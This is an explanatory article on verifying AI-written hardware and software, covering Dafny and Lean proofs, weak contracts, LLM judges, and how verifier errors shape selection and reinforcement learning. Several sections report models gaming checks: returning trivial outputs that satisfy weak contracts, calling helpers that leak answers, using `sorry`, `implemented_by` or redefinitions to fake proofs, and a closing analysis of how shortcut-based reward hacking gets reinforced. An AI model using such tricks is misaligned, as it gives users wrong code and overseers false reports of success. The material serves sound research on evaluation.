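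For the versions of the FormalRTL circuits without registers, exhaustive simulation could give much the same assurance as proof, because their inputs are small. A 16-bit adder has two 16-bit inputs, or about 4.3 billion possible pairs. At 100,000 pairs per second, a simulator could try them all in about 12 hours, and all the pairs for an 8-bit adder in less than a second. Proof becomes necessary for wider inputs and longer sequences, which the FormalRTL experiments didn't test. Li and colleagues also left complex control logic for later work.

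Proofs that cover unlimited time often don't finish for complex designs such as whole processors. MIT warns about these timeouts and uses bounded checking instead in its own processor exercise. Large chips contain many processors, memories and connections between them, so engineers usually prove properties of individual blocks and simulate the whole chip. Proofs of separate blocks can miss faults in how the blocks work together. For example, a chip will stop if two blocks each wait for a signal from the other before sending their own, even though both blocks can satisfy every rule written for them alone.

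## What does a formal proof about software prove?

Proof tools for software, like those for hardware, check whether any input can make the program break a stated rule. Loops make this hard because a loop may run any number of times. The programmer or an agent therefore writes down facts that stay true on every pass, so that the tool needs to examine only one pass.

### A contract and a loop invariant

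Here is the toy task from the first section in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Total(n: int) returns (s: int)
    requires n >= 1
    ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
    s := 0;
    var i := 0;
    while i < n
        invariant i <= n
        invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
    {
        i := i + 1;
        s := s + i;
    }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must hold when another program calls the method. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold when the method returns. Together they form the method's contract. The two `invariant` lines are loop invariants, which must hold before the first pass and after every pass.

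Dafny turns these lines into three questions:

1. Do the invariants hold at the start, when i and s are both 0? They do, because n is at least 1.
2. If they hold before a pass, do they hold after it? The pass adds i + 1 to the total, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so they do.
3. When the loop stops, do they imply the postcondition? The loop stops when i is at least n, and the first invariant limits i to n. So i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2.

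Dafny passes each question to an SMT solver, which extends the SAT solvers of the previous section to arithmetic and lists. The solver searches for values that would make the answer "no". No such values exist for this method, so the proof covers every n from 1 upwards, including 200,000,001, where `total_c` failed.

This is a proof by induction, and it can fail for the same reason as the hardware proofs. Without the line `invariant i <= n`, the proof would have to cover the case where the loop ends with n = 1, i = 2 and s = 3. The loop never reaches those values, but Dafny would still report an error in a correct program. An agent working in Dafny spends much of its effort finding invariants that are strong enough.

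### Solvers and proof terms

Verus does the same for Rust, a language widely used for low-level software. Its contracts and invariants are ghost code, which the compiler leaves out of the finished program.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term, a piece of code that has that type. If `h` is a proof that a = b, then `h.symm` is a proof that b = a. For the toy task, the term would spell out the whole induction. People and agents usually write tactics, which are commands that build the term step by step, and a small program called the kernel checks the finished term. If a faulty tactic builds a bad term, the kernel should reject it. Dafny's users have no such term to check, so they rely on the solver being right when it finds no counterexample.

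Explicit proofs take more work to write. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports results from Vericoding, a 2025 benchmark that supplies contracts in all three languages. At least one of the models tested succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Tan attributes the gap mainly to the solvers used by Dafny and Verus, which fill in steps that a Lean user has to supply.

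### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a sorting routine's contract requires only that its output be in order:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j ::
        0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
    r := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so it meets the contract. The missing requirement is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

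```dafny
    ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records how often each item occurs. With this line added, Dafny rejects the empty list for any input that has items in it. Here is how the two requirements treat four possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Output | In order | Rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No |
| [1, 3] | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes |
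| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes |

The proof about the empty list was sound, because the program met its contract on every input. But the contract was incomplete because it allowed wrong results, so no improvement to the proof tool would have helped. (Writers on specifications usually call a contract complete if it allows no wrong results, but Barr and colleagues would call it a sound oracle.)

For whole numbers, the two requirements together allow exactly one output for each input, but they don't limit how long the routine takes to produce it. A routine could meet both by trying every possible order until it found the right one, which for 20 items means up to 2.4 billion billion attempts. *P³* (2026) reports that two common benchmarks, VERINA and AlgoVeri, set no limits on running time, so agents sometimes pass with programs too slow to use.

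### Training a model on the verifier's verdict

Because the verifier needs no human help, Tan used it to train a model. The tasks were 883 programming problems that other researchers had translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each gave a description, a contract and an empty method. A model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote eight programs per training task, and each program earned a reward:

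- 1 if it compiled and Dafny verified it;
- 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny couldn't verify it;
- 0 if it didn't compile, or if it cheated by altering the contract or switching off the proof.

The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 and ended at 0.539. A program could earn 0.1 without a proof, so these averages aren't pass rates, though the first two are often quoted as 2.2% and 58.1%. At the peak, Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the programs.

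Tan then read the programs the model had written for five validation tasks at successive stages of training. One task, about packing cowbells, had a contract that required only that the result be zero or more, and the model returned 0. Another task asked for the area of a farm that remains after some land is taken out. Its contract compared the result with a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that already contained the formula, and the model called that function.

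Neither program altered its contract, so the safeguards didn't catch either one. The cowbell program gives wrong answers. The farm program's answers are right if the helper is right, but they don't show that the model could have worked out the formula. Only five tasks were inspected, so nobody knows how much of the 0.581 came from solutions like these.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in Vericoding for difficulty, for how well the contract matched the description, and for how much of the answer it gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. The same 7-billion-parameter model started at an average reward of 0.003 on these tasks, rose to 0.247, and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The new tasks were harder as well as cleaner, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure how much the model had been exploiting bad contracts.

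A larger model did better when it could see Dafny's error messages and try up to four times per task. Its success rate on the filtered validation tasks rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. It seems to have learned to write better first drafts rather than to repair them, since 87 of the 90 successes in the validation logs came on the first attempt.

### Rewarding a contract for what it rules out

Weak contracts do the most harm when a model also writes the contract. A model asked to add a contract to an existing program can write `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. Even a weak contract written in good faith can prevent Dafny from verifying programs that call the method, because Dafny checks those programs against the method's contract and ignores its code.

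In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write stronger contracts by testing the contracts on wrong outputs. For each program, a language model suggests inputs, and the system runs the program to get the outputs. The language model then proposes a wrong output for each input, preferably one that a weak contract would allow. A good contract should reject these pairs of inputs and wrong outputs.

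The last three columns show contracts of increasing strength for a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The first contract applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every item. The second also requires the result to be an item in the list, and the third adds that the result must be −1 for an empty list.

| Input | Right output | Wrong output | First contract | Second contract | Third contract |
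|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Reward | | | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |

Dafny can verify the program against all three, so a reward based only on verification would be the same for each. In SpecRL, a contract earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's answer, 0.15 more if the file compiles and 0.30 more if Dafny verifies it. Only a verified contract can earn up to another 0.50, in proportion to the share of wrong pairs it rejects.

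Under this scheme alone, `ensures true` would still earn 0.50 for a successful proof, while a serious contract that Dafny couldn't verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to trivial contracts, including `requires false`, which makes the contract apply to no input. They also give zero if the model changes the program or adds an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.

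They tested the trained models on 232 contest programs that they had not used in training. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with the same model trained only to imitate examples:

| Measure | Imitation only | With SpecRL |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, one attempt | about 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Verified, best of eight attempts | 11.2% | 16.8% |
| Wrong pairs rejected, one attempt | 18.2% | 24.3% |
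| Wrong pairs rejected, best of eight attempts | 21.4% | 27.0% |

The paper's headline gains of 50% and 26% are relative improvements in the two best-of-eight rows, and each is under six percentage points in absolute terms. The rejection figures are higher than the share of contracts that Dafny verified, so they must also include contracts it never verified.

The reward for verification matters because a contract can reject every wrong pair by rejecting all pairs, including the right ones. A smaller model trained without that reward rejected 29.4% of wrong pairs instead of 22.2%, but fewer of its contracts verified than before reinforcement learning began.

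Contracts written by people can be weak too. One program in the collection searches a list for a name and returns true or false. Its original contract set conditions only for when the program returned true, so a program that always returned false would have satisfied it. The original contract rejected two of eight wrong pairs, while SpecRL's contract rejected all eight.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can reject every pair in a finite set and still be incomplete. They also treat the program as correct when they score contracts, so the contract that scores best will describe any bugs the program has.

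### How often agents succeed

Agents have quickly become better at meeting a contract they are given. VERINA is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed the proof in 4.9% of cases, according to Tan. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives 25.4% for nine models combined in the original Vericoding tests, which included VERINA. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% with Lean's tools but no special strategy, and 74.6% with the planning method in *P³*. The conditions varied, but much of the rise probably comes from better models.

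Other benchmarks use more tasks or more realistic ones. VeriContest has 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust, which *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translates into Lean. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes 500 unproven statements from real Lean projects, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) runs agents on 100 of them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-file projects. Tan's Dalek-Bench comes from a cryptography library used by the messaging service Signal, and a typical task requires about ten supporting proofs before the main one.

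| Benchmark | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, proofs only | 1,325 of 1,325 theorems | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| VeriSoftBench, 100-task subset | 100 of 100 | Claude Opus 5 and others |
| Vero, code and proofs | 27 of 43 projects | GPT-5.5 |
| Dalek-Bench, 30-task sample | 5 of 30 | GPT-5.3 Codex |

The VeriContest result comes from Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier. The VeriContest paper had reported 13.95% for GPT-5.5, but that model had one attempt at each Verus proof, while Opus 5.5 could submit each Lean proof up to 40 times. Even so, most of Opus 5.5's proofs passed on the first submission. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, under the benchmark's own rules, and it failed on one. The newer model therefore seems to explain more of the improvement than the switch to Lean.

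Dalek-Bench has the lowest score and the oldest model in the table, so its score may not show what current agents can do. In Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual requirements but finished only 27 projects, because a project fails if even one proof is missing. Ye and colleagues chose this rule because a missing proof may mean the code is wrong.

Letting the agents choose the code sometimes made the proofs easier. In five cases, an agent replaced the original algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same requirements. The agents proved all 250 requirements in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code.

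### What one still has to trust

How far a proof can be trusted depends on the checker that accepted it. Dafny's checker includes a solver and the software that translates programs into formulas for the solver. Lean's kernel is much smaller, and others have written independent kernels that can check the same proof. In one of Lwin's tests, a second checker accepted all 69 proofs it could check.

A proof also depends on its axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets a user leave a proof unfinished by adding an axiom that can prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a grader can check for this one. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 of the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 82 if the proofs could use only the three standard axioms. Some of the projects' own theorems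 already depended on `sorry`, so the difference isn't necessarily due to cheating.

A grader must also check that the theorem's meaning hasn't changed. In Lean's mathematical library, `IsGreatest` means that a number belongs to a set and no member is larger. Lwin warns that an agent could redefine it to mean only that the number belongs to the set. The theorem would look unchanged, but the agent could then "prove" that 3 is the greatest member of {3, 5}.

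The program that runs can also differ from the one that was proved. Dafny translates verified code into languages such as C# and Java, and the proof doesn't cover errors in that translation or in the compiler that follows. Lean has an instruction, `implemented_by`, that makes the compiled program run a different function from the one in the proof. Programmers use it for speed, but an agent could use it to cheat. The grader for Vero checks for such tricks, and 14% of the requirements that GPT-5.5 left unproven failed because the grader flagged the solution as cheating.

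The VeriContest proofs rely on two more translations, one of the programs and one of the contracts. The proofs are about Lean versions of the Rust programs, so a translation error could make a proof apply to a different program. Serbanuta and colleagues compared the Rust and Lean versions on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems and found no differences, but the other 902 programs had no completed comparison. The team also had to rewrite the contracts. Tests confirmed 658 of the rewritten contracts, and reviews or answer checks covered another 211. Nobody checked the remaining 138 individually, but the samples reviewed from the same groups contained no errors.

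Finally, we have to trust the translation from ordinary language into logic, which no proof can check completely. Proofs can expose some mistakes. If a sorting contract required each item to be strictly larger than the one before, no program could meet it for the input [3, 3]. In Vero, an agent can submit a proof that a requirement is impossible to meet, which alerts the benchmark's builders to the mistake. This check would miss the contract that allowed an empty list, because programs can meet that contract easily.

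*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark with 161 reference specifications in Lean, and found that 80 were arguably wrong. Some descriptions also had more than one defensible reading, so a new specification could differ from the reference without being wrong. Models also struggle to turn descriptions into specifications. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from the plain description at the first attempt in 92% of cases, but an acceptable contract in only 48%.

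## When can a language model be the judge?

A language model can compare a request in ordinary words with the contract or code written for it, so it can assess things that proofs and tests handle badly. Suppose a user asks for a helpful error message when a settings file is missing, and an agent's patch prints "Error 2". A test that only requires an error will pass, but a model can flag the message as unhelpful. It can also flag that the agent copied the same forty lines into three files, or that a new command-line option behaves unlike the program's others.

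### Reading, following a rubric and running the program

The simplest judge reads the request and the patch and gives a verdict. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a judge can't inspect any code beyond the changed lines. It can't check, for example, whether another file relies on a function the patch altered.

Other judges apply a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* describes a system in which a model writes a rubric for the task, and a judging stage then estimates what share of the requirements a patch meets, giving some more weight than others. The instructions ask for criteria that any correct solution can satisfy. For the Django date widget, that would allow "an oversized number doesn't crash the widget" but not "the widget returns 0-0-0".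 The evaluation distinguishes badly chosen criteria from wrong verdicts, because a judge can apply a bad criterion correctly. An automated search selected the rubric-writing prompt by comparing results with the benchmark's pass/fail labels, so the rubrics may reflect some of the tests' errors.

A third kind of judge is an agent that can run the program as well as read it.

### Hardware reviewers that reject correct designs

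*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests judges that can only read the code. It has 114 hardware designs, each with a specification, a correct Verilog module and a faulty one. Code-writing models produced 97 of the faulty modules in failed attempts at the task, and engineers wrote the faults in the other 17 by hand. In simulation, every correct module passes its testbench and every faulty one fails. The judge saw the specification and one of the two modules, and had to say without using tools whether the module was correct.

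These are the results for 12 reviewers:

| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
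| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |

Altogether, the reviewers rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. Mahmud read the rejections and found that the reviewers had sometimes misunderstood Verilog rules, required things the specification didn't, such as a particular delay or style of reset, or treated legal SystemVerilog as an error.

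Half the modules in the benchmark are faulty, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the flags than they would in a batch with fewer faults. Suppose an engineer submits 1,000 modules, of which 900 are correct. At the measured rates, GPT-4.1 would flag 627 of them, and 529 of those would be correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 would flag 112, of which 16 would be correct. GPT-4.1's rejections would therefore be nearly worthless, but its approvals would still be useful, since only about 2 of the 373 modules it approved would be faulty.

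A reviewer that rejects most code will catch most bugs, but sometimes for the wrong reason. Mahmud had two other models check the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections, and they judged that 94% identified the real fault. Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. Both checking models rated explanations from their own developer's models more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

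Tests with planted faults made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. On 42 designs that had both real bugs and planted faults, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 simple mutants, which are small planted changes to the code. A mutant may change one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake is in code that looks reasonable throughout.

In a few cases, the reviewers were right and the simulation was wrong. Mahmud removed six further pairs because the supposedly faulty module did the same job as the correct one. One of these modules copied its input to its output. The simulator didn't run the copying step until the input first changed, so the output was unset at the start and 2 of 100 comparisons failed. All 12 reviewers called the module correct. The six pairs would have made up half of the bugs counted as missed if they had stayed in.

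The modules are short, between 6 and 134 lines, and most of the designs come from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training. The best reviewers' error rates could be much higher on a large, unfamiliar design.

### Asking for the reasons first

The reviewers' answer form put the verdict before the reason. A model writes its answer in order, so unless it reasons privately first, it gives a verdict before doing any analysis. In 15 answers, a model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then explained that the module computed the reverse of what the specification required.

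Mahmud moved the reason ahead of the verdict and told the models to trace the signals step by step. The change mattered most for models that had been giving short answers:

| Reviewer | Faulty modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% → 8.8% | 58.8% → 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% → 14.0% | 53.5% → 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% → 3.5% | 38.6% → 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% → 3.5% | 28.9% → 19.3% |
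| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% → 36.0% | 41.2% → 28.9% |

For the first three models, Mahmud also tried each change separately. Moving the reason raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Asking for a trace after the verdict lowered it by 1 point, and making both changes raised it by 13.

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, but its approvals became less informative. By the formula in the first section, an approval multiplied the odds that a module was correct by about 23 before the change and about 9 after it. The estimate of 23 is very uncertain because it rests on only two missed bugs. Still, higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make a judge safer for a team that uses it mainly to approve designs.

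Asking one model five times and taking the majority verdict didn't help. Each of the three models tested this way gave the same answer all five times on 93 to 94% of the modules, so most of the errors were repeated and voting couldn't remove them. Comparing different models worked better. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those. An engineer would then simulate the nine they disagreed on.

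### A judge that runs the code

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Judge, a judge that can run commands in the same container as the agent it assesses. The paper's benchmark has 489 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual collection. In the hardest setting, the agent gets only the source code and the issue, and has to install the dependencies, make the repair and write tests for it. Fixed grading scripts work poorly in this setting because each agent arranges its work differently.

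For a code change on its own, SWE-Judge gives one score for reading the patch and another for running it:

| Score | Reading | Running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty, unrelated or fundamentally wrong | Tests of the new behaviour fail or can't run |
| 1 | Right direction, but incomplete or broader than necessary | Those tests pass, but something else breaks |
| 2 | Correct, complete and aimed at the cause | All the tests pass, with no new failures |

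A patch counts as solved only if it scores 2 on both. Annotators confirmed SWE-Judge's verdicts on 95.6% of 113 code changes, and their scores matched its assessments in 96.9% of 489 end-to-end attempts. They also examined 371 cases in which SWE-Judge and the grading scripts gave different results, and agreed with SWE-Judge in 366 and with the scripts in 2.

Agreement may well be lower elsewhere, for two reasons. The annotators who settled the disagreements read SWE-Judge's scores and reasoning first, which may have swayed them. And in the experiment by Wu, Feng and colleagues, developers who judged patches independently often disagreed.

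SWE-Judge was also given the reference solution. When Guan and colleagues removed it, the scores for reading rose by 18.4 percentage points, so the judge had relied on the reference to find many of the faults. A developer who asks an agent for something new has no reference to supply. A judge that has a reference can also penalise a valid alternative, because the end-to-end rubric gives its top mark only to code that is "highly aligned" with the reference's direction.

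A judge that can run code doesn't always do so. In the end-to-end evaluations, SWE-Judge read the patch and the reference every time, but it ran tests in only 45.7% of cases and wrote its own checking scripts in 34.6%.

SWE-Judge became too generous without a reference. The hardware reviewers never had a reference, and most of them were too strict. Anyone adopting a judge therefore has to measure how often it is too generous and how often it is too strict on work like their own.

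### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

Project maintainers judge more than whether a patch works, so their decisions are a useful standard for checking the verdicts of tests and models. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

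The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower than they did on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

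That half isn't a false accept rate, because the maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. An agent could probably have fixed many of the style and convention problems after a reviewer's comment, as human contributors do, but the agents had only one attempt. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found the tests unfair on one task.

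Approval by a maintainer doesn't show that a patch does what it promises. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged fixes that agents had written for slow code. Of 30 fixes, 18 delivered the promised improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show an improvement. It is hard to tell from a patch how much faster a program will be, but timing the old and new versions measures this directly.

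### The model proposes and a run decides

The same approach works for many of a model's claims. Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong patches. A test blocks a wrong patch if the reference solution passes it and the wrong patch fails it, but the reference solution failed most of these tests. In a second step, a model judged whether each test would block its patch, and Rajan checked those judgments by running the tests.

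Across four versions of the experiment, the judge gave the verdict "blocks" 92 times. Running the tests could check 61 of these verdicts, and 30 of those 61 were wrong. In 14 of the 30, the test failed on the reference solution, which a single run on the reference would expose. Three versions discarded such tests before the judging step, but 16 of their 42 checkable verdicts were still wrong because the tests passed on both patches and so blocked nothing. In the version without this filter, the judge rated 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as now safe, but running the tests confirmed only one.

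Rajan therefore recommends judging code by running it wherever possible. The model still has to come up with a test, but the test counts only if it passes on the reference and fails on the wrong patch. Under this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 patches that model reviewers had called wrong. For the other 34, the model never wrote a test that met both conditions.

The toy task shows why this works better for objections than for approvals. If a model says that `total_c` fails on large numbers, it can give 200,000,001 as an example, and running `total_a` and `total_c` on that number gives different totals. If it says that `total_b` is wrong for odd numbers because whole-number division drops a half, running `total_b` on 3 gives the correct total, 6. One input is enough to test each objection, but no single run can confirm that `total_b` is always right.

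Requiring reviewers to supply a failing input could therefore remove many of the false alarms in hardware review, though Mahmud didn't test this. If a reviewer misunderstood a Verilog rule, the simulated output would differ from the one it predicted. But simulation wouldn't expose a requirement the reviewer had invented. For example, a reviewer might wrongly claim that the answer must arrive in the next clock cycle, and the simulation would show it arriving one cycle later, as the reviewer predicted.

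The OpenTitan study divided the work in the same way, with a model writing assertions and a proof tool testing them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also splits the work this way when it grades tests written by agents. The tests must pass when run on working code and fail when the relevant part is replaced with an empty stub. A model then uses a rubric to judge whether the tests cover everything they should. The rubric also covers the tests' placement and style, but those criteria don't affect whether the agent passes.

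### What remains a matter of judgment

A confirmed difference in behavior between two patches doesn't always show that one is wrong. Rajan ran 873 patches from an agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests, and found 169 that behaved differently from the reference on a case the issue describes. A model reviewed the 169 and classified 60 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. The harmless ones differed in things like ordering or formatting. A second model, which hadn't seen those verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and classified 32 others as wrong.

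The share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough. Running the patches reduced 873 cases to 169, but it couldn't determine what each issue required, and no person labelled any of the cases.

A language model that judges readability usually can't offer a failing input to support its opinion. Researchers can only compare that opinion with those of people, such as the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR. Those maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged.

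## What happens when a verifier is used to select outputs or train an agent?

Developers also use verifiers to choose among an agent's attempts at a task and to train the model behind the agent. Besides distorting a score, a false accept may then give the user wrong code or make the model more likely to write similar code again.

### Trying again until something passes

Suppose an agent keeps attempting a task until one attempt passes the example verifier from the first section, which passes 20% of wrong outputs and fails 10% of correct ones. If one attempt in ten is correct, an attempt that passes has a one in three chance of being correct, as the first section showed. That chance is the same however many attempts failed before it.

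| Attempts allowed | Something passes | It is correct | It is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 79% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 96% | 32% | 64% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 33% | 67% |

More attempts bring the agent's success rate closer to 33% but never above it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, credits the general result to Stroebl and colleagues (2024), who found that false accepts limit how well this method can perform, no matter how much computing is used.

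When tasks vary in difficulty, allowing more attempts per task can lower the share of passes that are correct. Suppose 90% of attempts are correct on half the tasks and 1% are correct on the other half. With one attempt per task, 79% of the passes are correct. With up to ten attempts, only 53% are, because most of the extra passes come from the hard tasks, where a pass is usually wrong.

If the verifier gives a score, the agent can instead make a fixed number of attempts and submit the one that scores highest. The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, tested this in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). For each of 104 tasks that asked for a whole program, an evaluator agent scored up to four candidates from various models. The team then checked whether the highest-scoring candidate also did best on the original project's tests.

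Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Some repaired the candidate's bugs before grading it, or gave reasons to disregard failed tests. As the team revised the instructions to prevent this, the rate at which the evaluator's choice matched the one based on test results rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. The rate fell to 59.6% with a further version that had longer lists of rules.

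But the average loss from choosing the wrong candidate hardly changed, from 0.086 before the revisions to 0.089 at the 67.4% stage. The evaluator chose wrongly less often, so its wrong choices must have been worse on average.

### How a verdict changes a model

Reinforcement learning with a verifier repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, for example eight.
2. The verifier scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
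3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

A common version, GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If r₁ to r₈ are the scores, attempt i is reinforced by

(rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass then gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A wrong attempt that passes gets the same +1.73 as a correct one, so GRPO reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies.

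### Random errors mostly slow the learning

As in the first section, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the false accept rate and b the false reject rate. If the verifier's errors depend on nothing else about an attempt, the expected score is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.7p. A model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.41 on average, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 0.55. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. The constant a does not affect training, because every attempt's expected score includes it and subtracting the group's average removes it.

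The ranking holds as long as a + b is below 1. At 1, every model gets the same expected score, so the verdicts carry no information. Above 1, worse models score higher. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that developers should estimate 1 − a − b early, because random errors mostly slow training down if it is positive, but more computing won't help if it is zero or negative.

The two kinds of error don't do equal harm in practice. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on code, two runs both had 1 − a − b equal to 0.3. The model trained with mostly false rejects scored 16.0, and the one trained with mostly false accepts scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for a model trained on correct verdicts.

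Some models still learn when many verdicts are randomly wrong. In another experiment in the review, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of a set of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

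An improvement also doesn't prove that the verdicts were informative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems, since it could often reconstruct the rest of a problem's text from the first 60%. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

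### A shortcut that always passes

The formula assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that one kind of wrong attempt always does, such as a program that recognises the test and returns what it expects. Here is how it compares with honest work under the same verifier:

| Kind of attempt | Correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62 |
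| Perfect honest work | 100% | 0.90 |
| Shortcut | 0% | 1.00 |

The shortcut beats even perfect work, because the verifier sometimes rejects correct programs.

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two use the shortcut and pass, and the other six are honest, of which four pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.75. Subtracting that average gives each pass +0.25 and each failure −0.75, before any division by the standard deviation. The shortcuts average +0.25 and the honest attempts −0.08, so training makes the shortcut more common.

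An audit before training could easily miss this problem. If 1% of attempts use the shortcut at first, the verifier passes 22% of wrong attempts, barely more than usual. Once half of attempts use it, the verifier passes 77% of wrong attempts. Even then, a + b is only 0.87, so the condition from the previous calculation still holds even though training is pushing the model towards wrong answers.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. A model can learn to do this if it occasionally produces a shortcut during training and scores well when it does, even if it has no intention to deceive.

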